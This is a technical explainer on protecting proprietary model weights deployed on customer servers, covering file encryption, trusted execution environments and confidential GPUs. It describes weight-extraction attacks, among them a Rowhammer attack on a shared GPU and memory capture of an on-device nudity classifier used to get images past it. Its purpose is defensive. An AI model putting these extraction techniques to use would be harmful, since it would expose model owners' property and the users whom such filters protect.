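# Deploying AI model code and weights to a server without exposing them in plaintext

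## What has to stay secret, and from whom

A company that has trained an AI model usually runs it on computers of its own choosing and lets customers send in questions over the internet. Some customers cannot work that way. For example, a hospital may want a model to summarise patient records that its rules forbid from leaving the building. The company then ships the model to the hospital, which runs it on its own servers. This puts the company's most valuable property on a machine that other people control. Zero-plaintext deployment is the attempt to let the hospital use the model without ever holding it in plaintext, meaning in readable, usable form. (The scrambled form is called ciphertext.) The term "zero-plaintext deployment" has no settled definition, and similar phrases describe quite different arrangements.

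The hospital example is hypothetical, but vendors have announced similar deployments. At a Dell trade show in May 2026, NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers at customers' own sites, and that SpaceXAI would bring its models to Dell's on-premises systems. The selling point of both was that they would protect the model and the customer's data from exposure.

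Training a leading model takes months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing, and produces a file of learned numbers called the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that a competitor who steals this file can reuse it, adapt it or sell access to it at almost no further cost. Running the finished model, called inference, exposes the weights in more places than training does. Training tends to happen on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, while inference spreads over rented and shared machines, and the same unchanged file serves millions of requests.

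### Why disk encryption and TLS fall short

The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes data in transit, at rest and in use. TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects data in transit, and disk encryption protects data at rest. Neither protects data in use, which includes a model while it is answering questions.

The company sends the model file to the hospital over TLS, which stops anyone who intercepts the traffic from reading it, but the hospital's server receives the file in readable form. The server then writes it to an encrypted disk. Once the machine has started and unlocked that disk, the operating system passes decrypted contents to any program with permission to read them, and an administrator can grant that permission to any program. The company could also encrypt the model file separately, with a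 key the disk system does not have. But the program that serves the model must decrypt the file before it can compute, and the readable weights are then in main memory and on the GPU.

To answer a question, a neural network multiplies numbers that represent the question by its weights, layer after layer. It can't do this with numbers encrypted in the ordinary way. The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Claude developer Anthropic, therefore assumes that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Model files are commonly shipped encrypted, but according to OpenMLSys' *Security Protection of Models*, the model stays in plaintext in memory for as long as inference runs, and a thief can take it from there. Similarly, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI writes in its *Technical Position Paper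 on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of customers' virtual machines (the simulated computers they rent) without restriction, even when customers encrypt their disks and connections.

### The parties and their secrets

The model owner wants to keep the model secret. The data owner supplies the prompts and files that the model processes, and wants to keep those secret. The operator runs the server and has administrator rights and often physical access. The hospital is both operator and data owner. If it rented its machines from a hosting company, that company would be the operator, and the hospital, like the model owner, would have reason to distrust it.

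NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a three-way dilemma in which the model owner fears that the operator will extract the model, the operator fears that the owner's software is malicious, and the data owner fears that either of them will read the data. A deployment that protects only the model owner would require a hospital, for example, to run an outsider's program on its patients' records without being able to inspect it.

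Encryption adds two more parties, the chip manufacturer and the key broker, which is the service that holds the decryption key and controls its release. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns rights and duties to seven parties. The operator may launch, network and monitor the machine but may not have unencrypted weights, model keys or the contents of decrypted memory. The model provider gets no access to the customer's data stores or operational logs.

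The model owner's secrets need sorting, because they differ in how hard they are to hide.

The weights come first, though sometimes only a part of them matters. Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, study a service built on a public model plus a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for a task. They write its output as

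y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ)

where W₀ is the public base model, ΔW the private adapter, x the client's input and θ the settings for splitting text into tokens, numerical precision and decoding. The adapter, the input and the output need secrecy. The base model and the settings do not, but they must still be the ones that both sides approved, since swapping them would change the answer. Secrecy and integrity are separate requirements, and a component can need one without the other.

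Serving code is the program that loads the weights and runs them. It may contain optimisations that the owner would rather keep private, but it is harder to hide than the weights. ANSSI notes that a processor needs the initial program unencrypted to start it, so protected hardware guarantees that this program is unaltered but does not keep it secret. The owner can work around this by starting a small public program that fetches the secret code from encrypted storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting secrets in the starting program, because anyone who obtains the file can reverse-engineer it. They recommend a generic loader that every party can inspect. Training code, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists beside weights as a target for thieves, is easier to protect because the hospital does not need it and the company need not send it.

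The model's architecture and configuration, such as the number and width of its layers and the order of its operations, may also need to stay secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the architecture as just as secret as the weights. Designers of encrypted computation often treat it as public, which makes their task easier. The owner has to decide which assumption fits the product before comparing methods.

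The last item, the keys, is tiny, but the secrecy of everything else depends on it. Anyone with the decryption key and a copy of the encrypted file can decrypt the model.

### Encryption, hashes and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast, so it is the natural choice for a file of hundreds of gigabytes. AES-GCM, a common cipher, uses a key of at most 32 bytes and detects during decryption whether anyone has altered the ciphertext.

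A symmetric key still has to reach the right machine without anyone else obtaining it. Public-key encryption addresses this with a pair of keys. The recipient publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Public-key methods are slow on large files, so systems combine them with symmetric encryption. They encrypt the weights with a symmetric key, then encrypt that key with another key. This is called envelope encryption, and it lets an owner control access to a very large file by protecting a short key.

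A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length (384 bits for SHA-384). The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a file, but it doesn't reliably hide the file's contents, because anyone who can guess them can check the guess by hashing it.

A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is genuine and the message unchanged. Signatures can form chains. A chip maker signs the public key of each chip it sells, so anyone who trusts the chip maker can verify a statement signed by a particular chip. In a protected deployment, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches an approved value, the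 key broker encrypts the model's key so that only the protected software on that chip can decrypt it.

### Three meanings of "plaintext never appears on the server"

The weakest meaning of "without exposing them in plaintext" is that plaintext never appears on disk. The model is encrypted in transit and in storage, and the server decrypts it only into ordinary memory. Someone who steals a drive or finds a misplaced backup then can't read the model, provided the key was not stored with it, but an administrator who reads the server's memory can see all of the code and weights.

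A stronger meaning is that plaintext never appears outside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. NVIDIA uses the phrase in this sense when it writes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture* that the model is "never exposed in plaintext to the host". The last step of the procedure in that post decrypts the model inside protected memory. Anthropic words its claim about user data more carefully, describing the data as readable only within servers that can prove they are trustworthy.

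Under this meaning, plaintext does exist on the server. It is inside the processor during computation and, on a GPU with the same kind of protection, in the GPU's own memory. The hospital therefore has the readable weights in its building, behind a barrier that the chip maker built to keep the hospital's administrators from reading them. Whether that counts as "zero plaintext" depends entirely on the barrier.

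The strongest meaning is that plaintext never appears anywhere on the machine, because the server computes only on ciphertext. Homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on encrypted numbers, makes this possible in principle, but in June 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. Systems described as "encrypted inference" also usually protect the user's query, not the model. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on many GPUs, follows this usual set-up. The user encrypts the query, and the server holds the weights in plaintext because its operator is assumed to have the model already. This would not protect a company's weights if it shipped them to a hospital's server.

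Some designs fit none of these meanings neatly. They put altered weights on an unprotected GPU and keep the information needed to undo the alteration in a TEE. The original weights never appear on the GPU, but the altered ones are closely related to them, so the security depends on how hard it is to recover the originals without the information in the TEE.

### The attackers

ANSSI distinguishes attackers by what they can reach: another tenant, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer. Someone who steals storage can reach less than any of these, and two more attackers matter to model owners in particular.

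An attacker who steals storage gets a copy of a disk, a backup or a cloud storage folder. Encrypting the model files stops this attacker for now, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a patient thief can keep the ciphertext until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher. The encryption therefore has to hold for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

Another tenant runs software on the same physical machine. This is a stranger in a public cloud, but in the hospital it might be another supplier's application. A tenant is supposed to reach only its own resources. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists attacks a hostile tenant may attempt, including timing measurements and side channels, which are leaks through the observable effects of a computation rather than its output. A tenant who breaks out of its compartment may gain an administrator's powers.

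The administrator controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the layer that creates and runs virtual machines. This person can alter a program before it starts, read and write its memory while it runs, and copy anything it saves. Li and colleagues assume that such an attacker also controls the network and may replace files, replay old proofs of identity or redirect a key to the wrong machine. An outsider with a stolen administrator password has the same access as a dishonest administrator at the hospital. TEEs were designed to stop this attacker, but opinions differ on how well they do. NVIDIA writes in *Trust & Threat Model* that nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure should be able to see weights or keys through normal platform control. That claim depends heavily on what counts as "normal". ANSSI accepts that the technology makes attacks harder but considers it not secure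 enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Neither party denies that an administrator can still switch the machine off, which TEEs do not prevent.

ANSSI advises customers who distrust their provider to choose one they trust or buy their own hardware. This is sensible for a data owner, but a model owner selling to hospitals can follow it only by keeping the model in-house instead of deploying it to them.

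A person with physical access can read the memory chips and tap or alter the signals between components. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors explicitly exclude such attacks from the threats their TEEs must withstand. This is the most important exclusion in the hospital case, because the operator has physical access to the server. For the models whose theft would be most dangerous, a RAND study that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite recommends TEEs that protect against physical attack.

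Insiders at the key broker or the chip maker need no access to the hospital. Anyone who can edit the broker's release policy can grant themselves the key. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder takes over a model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and decrypts them after changing one policy. An insider at the chip maker could misuse the private keys used to certify genuine hardware. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a manufacturer colluding with a spy agency could make a fake TEE pass as a real one. A key broker that accepted the fake would send it the model's key, though the colluders would not necessarily be able to read a TEE already in operation.

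A customer who only sends queries has the least access of anyone but is the hardest to stop with encryption. They can record many questions and answers and use them to train an imitation of the model or infer facts about the original. Li and colleagues leave this attack outside their threat model, and so does *Cerium*, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic include defences against extracting a deployed model among the model owner's requirements. Limiting the number of queries can help, but hiding the weights better cannot, because the attack uses only the questions and answers.

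A real opponent may combine several of these positions. The hospital has the disks and administrator passwords, controls the building, and can query the model without limit. A hosting company that serves other people's customers usually has the same access to the disks, passwords and building, but it can't read the questions and answers if the data owner has encrypted those too.

### An ideal guarantee

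Allen and colleagues describe a TEE as a black box that conceals everything by default and reveals only selected data to selected users. Cryptographers make this description exact by asking whether someone without the secret could fake everything the operator sees.

Let w stand for the secrets (the weights, and the code if that is secret too) and x for the inputs to the model. Let View(w, x) be everything the operator can observe: stored files, readable memory, network traffic, timings. Let Allowed(w, x) be the inputs and outputs that the operator may legitimately see, and Leak(w, x) a list of further facts that the designer concedes in advance. The deployment keeps w confidential if there is an efficient program, the simulator Sim, such that for every w and x

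Sim(Allowed(w, x), Leak(w, x)) ≈ View(w, x)

where ≈ means that no feasible test can tell the two sides apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Sim receives nothing about w except what is in Allowed and Leak. If it can still produce a convincing imitation of the operator's whole view, then the real view is of no extra use for learning w, because the operator could have run Sim instead.

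The definition requires a designer to state what the system leaks. *Cerium* acknowledges that its design reveals the size of the input, the number of tokens the model generates, and the identity or architecture of the model. Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers a hosted service that hides customers' prompts, acknowledges that timing, message sizes and the name of the model in use remain visible. An encrypted file also reveals roughly how many weights the model has, unless the owner pads the file. At two bytes per weight, for example, a 140-gigabyte file holds about 70 billion weights.

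Decrypting into ordinary memory fails the test when the operator is an administrator, because the view then contains w itself. With protected hardware, the result depends on how far the view extends. If it stops at the edge of the chip and the chip gives off no unlisted signals, a simulator is conceivable. Each side channel adds something to the view that Sim must be able to fake, and each physical probe extends the view further into the chip. The Confidential Computing Consortium sets a more modest goal than the definition, in a passage that Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt. It aims to make reading a TEE's contents no longer "an economically or logically viable attack", and whether a system achieves that depends on the attacker's budget.

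Even if the simulator is perfect, the hospital still has every question it asked and every answer it received, because Allowed includes them. If these are enough to train a good imitation of the model, the company has lost something even though the deployment meets the definition. The definition also doesn't cover whether the answers are correct.

### API access, open weights and protected deployment

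A company can serve the hospital in three ways, which NVIDIA compares in its reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' own machines, last updated in June 2026. With API access, the company keeps the model and the hospital sends in data. With open weights, the hospital receives the model in readable form. With protected deployment, the company sends the hospital an encrypted model, which is decrypted inside a TEE on the hospital's premises.

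| Arrangement | Where the model runs | What it protects, according to NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Servers the model owner has chosen | The model |
| Open weights | The customer's environment | The customer's data |
| Protected deployment | The customer's environment | Both |

The table comes from NVIDIA, a vendor, and "both" is subject to exclusions listed elsewhere in the same document: side channels, physical attack, a compromised key-release administrator, and malicious software supplied by the model provider. The table also omits a fourth option, which is to run an API inside TEEs. Cohere's hosted service does this, keeping prompts encrypted until they are inside the protected hardware, where Cohere's own staff can't reach them. A hospital whose rules allow records to leave the building in that form may not need the model on its premises. If an openly published model is good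 enough for summarising records, there are no secret weights to protect.

The model owner has weaker protection in the table's last row than in its first. Under API access the hospital can only send queries, while under protected deployment it can also copy the disks, control the operating system and open the case. The company accepts these risks so that the patient records can stay where they are. The size of the risks depends on how the company keeps the weights unreadable.

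## Encrypting the files and decrypting them in ordinary memory

The simplest approach targets only the weakest of the three meanings of zero plaintext. The company ships encrypted files, and the serving program decrypts them into ordinary memory each time it starts. This needs no special hardware, so it works on servers the hospital already owns, and it adds little delay once the model has loaded. It protects the files if a drive is stolen, a backup leaks, or a curious employee copies them to a memory stick.

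### A folder that decrypts on read

ENC (Encrypted Coding) is an open-source tool that encrypts folders of code and decrypts them in ordinary memory. Its developer worked on trading algorithms and explains on ENC's *Collaboration* page that putting them on a rented server exposed them to anyone with administrator rights or disk access.

ENC places a decrypting filesystem between the disk and the programs that use the code. According to ENC's *Security* page, the server's disk holds only files encrypted with AES-256-GCM, and never the key. According to its *Project Management* page, ENC derives the master key from a password the owner chooses when creating a project. The owner enters this password to mount the project, which then appears as an ordinary folder. When a program opens a file there, the filesystem fetches the ciphertext, decrypts the part the program requested and returns it. ENC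 closes the folder after ten minutes without activity, or as soon as the connection drops.

ENC's *Features & Roadmap* page lists encrypted storage and in-memory decryption among the present features. They suit a developer who works on their own code on a remote machine. The company in the hospital example needs something else, which is to run its code on a customer's server, and that part of ENC is only a plan. Under the workflow in ENC's *Client-Side Secure Deployment with RAM-Only Execution*, labelled "Upcoming", a vendor would set up an encrypted project on the client's server, mount it read-only and start a Python program from the mounted folder. The disk would hold only ciphertext throughout, but the key and the readable code would move:

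| State of the project | Where the key is | Where the readable code is |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | With the vendor | Nowhere on the server |
| Mounted | In the server's memory | Nowhere, until a program opens a file |
| Running | In the server's memory | In the memory of ENC, Python and possibly the operating system |
| Closed again | With the vendor, if ENC wipes its memory | In Python's memory, until Python exits |

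The last column differs from the plan because readable code cannot be confined entirely to the memory of ENC's own process, where the plan puts it. Python must receive the code to run it, and the operating system, which carries the data from ENC to Python, may keep a copy too. Wiping ENC's memory would not remove those copies. If the operating system runs short of memory, it may also write some of the memory's contents to disk, and the hospital's administrator decides whether they are encrypted there.

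A thief who has the encrypted files can keep guessing the password indefinitely, so a weak password leaves the files vulnerable even if the cipher is strong. Someone at the company also has to re-enter the password whenever the hospital's server restarts, even at night, before the program can run. The company could avoid this by storing the password on the server, but then a stolen disk would contain both the encrypted files and the password.

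### Encrypting the model file itself

A model's weights usually sit in one or more very large files, and a serving program may load them piece by piece. If the owner encrypted a whole file, the server would have to decrypt all of it before loading any of it. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by encrypting each tensor (a block of weights) with its own random key. It builds on Safetensors, a widely used format in which a short header lists each tensor's name, shape and position, and the numbers follow. CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and signs it so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. A master key encrypts the tensor keys, and the loader can request the master key from a key broker, so nobody has to type a password.

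The resulting file works with vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models. The owner can also encrypt only some tensors, which would suit a public model with a few private additions. But anyone with the file can read the tensors' names and shapes in its header and infer much of the architecture from them, so the format is a poor choice for an owner who wants to keep the architecture secret.

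The file can include rules about where the model may run. The broker enforces some of them, and the loader checks the rest on the customer's machine, where an administrator could replace the loader with one that skips the checks. Zhu and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. Their threat model is someone who has the file but not the keys, and it doesn't cover the model after decryption.

*SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) uses encrypted model files on customers' own devices, with a prototype on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer. The owner trains a model in the cloud, saves it in the standard ONNX format and encrypts it with the XSalsa20 cipher. The app decrypts the model in memory while running. SODA also has to work offline, so the device must be able to obtain the key on its own. The design depends on the explicit assumption that an attacker cannot inspect the memory of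 a running program.

The SODA experiments also show that encryption does little against a customer who only sends queries. On small models that recognise physical activities or handwritten digits, random queries revealed the range of possible answers about as well whether or not the attacker could read the model file. Without access to the file, the attack took up to 199 times as long because the attacker did not know which of the collected measurements the model used. SODA therefore adds a detector for suspicious queries, which reached 89% accuracy in fewer than 50 queries but would not catch an administrator who could read the program's memory and so had no need to send queries.

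### Can the administrator read it?

ENC's *Introduction* says that even the server's administrator "cannot peek" into project files. This is true only if the project has a good password and is not mounted. Filesystems of this kind often refuse other accounts access to the mounted folder, but an administrator can act as the account that mounted it, read the memory of the programs involved, or replace the program that receives the password. On Open Hub, a directory of open-source software, the summary of an older tool called EncFS makes the more modest claim that encrypted filesystems protect against offline attacks, such as the loss of a notebook or a backup.

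Encrypted model files have the same weakness. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) studied an Android service from Google that detects nudity in images on the phone. Google had not encrypted the model, and the researchers found it by searching the service's files, so the case does not test encryption. They also considered storing the model only as ciphertext, or downloading it straight into memory. Either method would defeat a search of the disk, but someone with privileged access could still capture the model as it loads. Most of the software that runs such models is open source, which makes the moment of loading easy to find.

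With the extracted model, they could alter harmless images imperceptibly so that the service blurred them, and the same method could get explicit images past it. Every Android device with the service has the same model, so one extracted copy is enough to attack all of them. A company that ships one model to a hundred hospitals has a similar problem, because an attacker needs only the copy at the least careful hospital.

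It is less clear how often such extraction succeeds in practice. The best-known figures come from *Mind Your Weight(s)*, a 2021 survey of mobile apps by Sun, Sun and colleagues. As summarised in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and 66% of the protected models could still be extracted. Later evidence is more favourable to encryption. In a pilot study for *THEMIS* (2025), an earlier method of extracting models from memory failed on nearly half of the encrypted models, and *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, reports that memory extraction often works in the laboratory but fails on real apps.

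These failures should not reassure the company much. In the THEMIS pilot, the tool did not recognise some apps' custom decryption functions, and some of the models it did recover lacked the information needed to use them. Neither problem came from the cipher itself, and both are problems for someone running one tool on many unfamiliar apps. A hospital administrator has a single target and unlimited time, and the target probably uses well-known serving software with public source code. The custom loader may add some days to that person's work, which is some protection for a cheap model but very little for one that cost millions to train.

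### Another customer on the same GPU

Even an attacker without administrator rights may be able to reach the weights if they share a GPU with the model. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GPU common in workstations and available from cloud providers. The victim ran a language model continuously while the attacker ran ordinary programs on the same GPU.

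The attack used Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which accessing one row of cells very rapidly flips bits in a neighbouring row. These flips corrupted the tables that determine which memory a program can access. The attacker's program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, where the weights were in plaintext however well the owner had encrypted the file.

Copying out a model of about 16 gigabytes took roughly a minute and a half. The team then spent about 15 minutes computing simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the share of zeros, and comparing them with those of four known models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. They identified the right family for every version they tried, including fine-tuned ones. Similarity to the right family was at least 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, except for one version of Gemma at 0.97. The margin was sometimes narrow,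 as the Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2. The team did not try to turn the copied weights back into a working model, although the weights had already left the victim's control.

They also moved from the GPU to the host computer and gained full administrator rights there. With those rights, an attacker can also try to steal the key.

In the demonstration, Lin and colleagues produced real bit flips on only one GPU model, with error-correcting memory switched off. Two cloud providers they checked offered such GPUs with it off by default, since it can slow the GPU by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. They expect error correction to make the attack harder but not impossible. When they wrote, no one had demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, which usually run the largest models. The hospital can reduce the risk considerably by switching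 error correction on and keeping other people's programs off the GPU, but the company has no way to make sure that it does.

### Scattering the weights

*CloakLM* accepts that the weights must be readable in GPU memory and tries to make a copy of that memory hard to use. Serving software normally places weights in long unbroken stretches, in the order of the model's layers, so a thief who copies the memory can work out where each layer begins. The GPU translates each address a program uses into a physical one, so software can move the data without affecting the program. CloakLM uses this to spread the weights over randomly chosen 2-megabyte pages, and it can reshuffle them later. It also loads the layers in random order and fills the connection between processor and GPU with dummy traffic to slow down copying.

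For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the share of address ranges in unbroken stretches of physical memory fell from 91% to 2.4%. The researchers then attacked their own system by copying the memory and reordering the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time with it, because 64 megabytes fill 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

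This protection adds little overhead. A shuffle takes between 1.5 and 3 seconds, and the researchers measured no slowdown between shuffles. The dummy traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. The benefit is also small. An attacker needs a little over eight minutes to copy 48 gigabytes, up from 45 seconds, but a model may stay in memory for weeks.

The test covered a thief who tries page orders blindly. A thief who used the pages' statistics to sort them, much as Lin and colleagues used statistics to tell model families apart, might do better. More fundamentally, anyone who can read the table of addresses can put the pages back in order. The researchers describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and assume that the serving machine's operating system and drivers are trustworthy. They also exclude attackers who gain extra privileges through software, so CloakLM probably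 does not protect against GPUBreach, which takes control of the address tables. CloakLM may help a company that runs its own system on rented hardware and is worried about a device on the connection or a neighbouring machine, but it does not protect against the hospital's administrator, who controls the operating system.

### Which attackers this stops

Encrypting the files and decrypting them in ordinary memory stops people who steal the storage, and hospital staff without administrator rights, from reading the model. Another tenant on the server would first have to break the isolation provided by the operating system or the GPU, and once they have, encrypting the files doesn't protect the model.

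Encryption does not stop an administrator from copying the model, but it makes copying a deliberate act that is hard to pass off as an accident. That may be enough when a contract binds the customer and the model is not valuable enough to risk a lawsuit over. A company that can't trust the hospital not to copy the model needs a processor that keeps the model's memory unreadable even to the operating system.

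## Decrypting only inside protected hardware

Chip makers now sell processors with TEEs, so the hospital's server can decrypt the model inside a TEE instead of in ordinary memory. NVIDIA promotes its reference architecture for confidential containers, which are packaged programs that run in a TEE, as a way for model providers to deploy proprietary weights in customers' data centres.

### From encrypted programs to confidential GPUs

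In 2000 a group at Stanford University proposed XOM (execute-only memory), a processor with a built-in private key. A software seller would encrypt a program so that only one particular processor could decrypt it, and the readable instructions would never leave the chip. The operating system could start and stop the program but not read it. However, an attacker who controlled the memory could put back an old encrypted value, and the processor would decrypt it as if it were current. AEGIS, a design that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 2003, countered this with a tree of hashes over the whole memory. The processor kept the top hash, so it could detect any old or altered value.

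Intel brought related ideas to ordinary processors in 2015 with Software Guard Extensions (SGX). SGX sets aside memory for an enclave, a TEE that protects part of one program. Early versions also used a hash tree. *SECURETF* (Le Quoc, Gregor and colleagues, 2021) reports that they had room for only about 94 megabytes of code and data. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is about 1,500 times larger. *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2023) reports that later server processors allow up to 512 GiB. Intel removed the hash tree to make this possible, which also removed some protection against hardware attacks.

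Programmers also had to adapt their software to run in an enclave. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) avoid most of that work by protecting a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM. An existing model server can run inside one with its usual operating system. The disadvantage is a larger trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly to protect the secret. A flaw anywhere in the VM's operating system could expose the weights.

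Large language models run on GPUs, and a GPU outside the protected area would need the weights in readable form. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the protected area from the processor to the GPU, starting with its Hopper generation. The work built partly on film copy protection, for which NVIDIA's GPUs already isolated the memory that held decrypted video frames. Engineers adapted this isolation for computing, but on the older Ampere generation it could keep only data secret, not code. The H100, a Hopper GPU, protects both. NVIDIA released this feature to early users in July 2023.

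### How a confidential VM keeps the host out

The hospital's server still needs a hypervisor to start the confidential VM, give it processor time and connect it to the network. The processor has to allow this without revealing the VM's contents.

Protected hardware first encrypts the memory of the virtual machine (VM). The memory controller, a circuit between the processor and its memory chips, encrypts whatever the VM writes to memory and decrypts it when the VM reads it back. The processor creates the key at startup, and the hypervisor cannot read it. Data inside the processor is in plaintext, but someone who copies the contents of the memory chips gets only ciphertext.

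A hypervisor could tamper with a VM's memory even if that memory is encrypted. It normally decides which physical page of memory backs each address that the VM uses, so it could swap two encrypted pages or restore an old one. AMD's current version, SEV-SNP, therefore keeps a table that records each page's owner and the address where the page should appear. The processor checks this table and blocks writes from anyone else. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) recommends SEV-SNP over plain SEV because it protects against memory tampering. In TDX, a small program signed by Intel manages the VM's private pages, running in a processor mode that the hypervisor cannot enter. Both systems also hide the processor's registers whenever the hypervisor interrupts the VM, since the registers may contain a key or a few weights.

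The VM has to exchange data with the outside world, so it can mark some pages as shared. The hypervisor and connected devices can read those pages. Software inside the VM must encrypt anything secret before putting it there.

These protections would not help if the model's key went to a VM the company had not approved, such as one with a copying tool added. The key broker therefore checks a signed hash of the VM before it releases the key. The hardware computes this hash, called a measurement, from the VM's initial contents as the hypervisor loads them. The hospital can still start an altered VM, but that VM will not receive the key.

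A measurement covers only what was in memory at the start. If the VM later reads a program from disk, the measurement won't show whether someone has altered it. The software that starts first has to verify the rest, usually by checking hashes or signatures, and the company has to make sure that it does.

### From the confidential VM to the GPU

The weights have to travel from the confidential VM to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards. The hospital could attach a bus analyser, a common piece of test equipment, and record everything that crosses the connection. NVIDIA's design encrypts the traffic as follows:

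1. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and its hardware blocks the host from most of its controls and from a protected region of GPU memory.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, agrees on a fresh encryption key with the GPU's firmware. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive the same key over a line that others can read.
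3. The VM checks a signed report on the GPU's identity and state. The GPU accepts no work until this check has succeeded.
4. The driver encrypts a block of weights and puts it in a bounce buffer, a shared area of main memory that the GPU can reach.
5. The GPU fetches the block, checks it for alterations, decrypts it and writes it into the protected region.

The GPU then computes on the unencrypted weights. Results return by the same route in reverse, and the hardware stops any part of the GPU from writing unencrypted data outside the protected region. In the implementation that NVIDIA describes in *Reference Implementations*, the host has no NVIDIA driver because the only one is in the confidential VM.

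An attacker could record an encrypted message and send it again later. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that, to prevent this, the VM and the GPU each count the messages and mix the count into the encryption. The receiver uses its own count and ignores any number that arrives with the message, so an old message no longer decrypts. When the VM shuts down, the GPU destroys the keys, resets itself and erases its memory.

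Newer hardware can do without the bounce buffer. The GPU reads the VM's private memory directly, and circuits at both ends of the PCIe connection encrypt the traffic. This requires support from the processor, the GPU and any switch between them.

A large model may also need more than one GPU. The weights in the 70-billion-parameter example take up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. On Hopper, this traffic is unencrypted even when the GPUs are in their protected multi-GPU mode, so someone who managed to tap NVLink might learn about both the prompts and the model. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, encrypts NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists a maximum of eight GPUs.

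### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

Descriptions of confidential GPUs differ on whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys used to encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it is. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) instead describes a memory region behind hardware firewalls. A firewall blocks access by software and requests that arrive over the GPU's connectors, but only encryption would hide the weights from someone who could read the memory chips directly.

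Hopper relies on the firewall. The H100 keeps its data unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. NVIDIA's engineers considered this memory safe from common physical tools such as interposers, probes placed between a component and its socket. The white paper's phrase about keys comes from a passage about a hypervisor that cuts off a VM, and probably refers loosely to the keys for data travelling to and from the GPU.

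Among Blackwell GPUs, memory encryption appears to vary by product. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition has its memory chips outside the GPU package, on the circuit board, where the wiring is easier to reach. NVIDIA (2025) states in its August 2025 release notes that this GPU encrypts the data it exchanges with external memory. The entries for Hopper and for the B200, a larger Blackwell GPU with memory inside the package, contain no such statement. The B200 therefore probably keeps data unencrypted in memory behind a firewall, as Hopper does, but the only evidence for this is the omission.

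Public claims about Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, mostly concern connections. StorageReview describes every bus in a Rubin rack as "encrypted in transit", but it is unclear whether this includes the short connection between the GPU and the memory in its package. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect GPU memory, but that could mean blocking access with a firewall rather than encrypting the memory.

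| GPU | Where its memory is | Weights in GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs over NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper H100 | Inside the package | Readable, behind a firewall | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 | Inside the package | Probably readable, behind a firewall | Encrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | On the circuit board | Encrypted | No NVLink |
| Rubin | Inside the package | Unclear | Encrypted |

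An owner who wants encrypted GPU memory can use the RTX PRO 6000, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory, and in August 2025 NVIDIA supported only one such GPU per confidential VM. The example model would fit only if the company compressed it to about one byte per weight.

### Secret code needs a public loader

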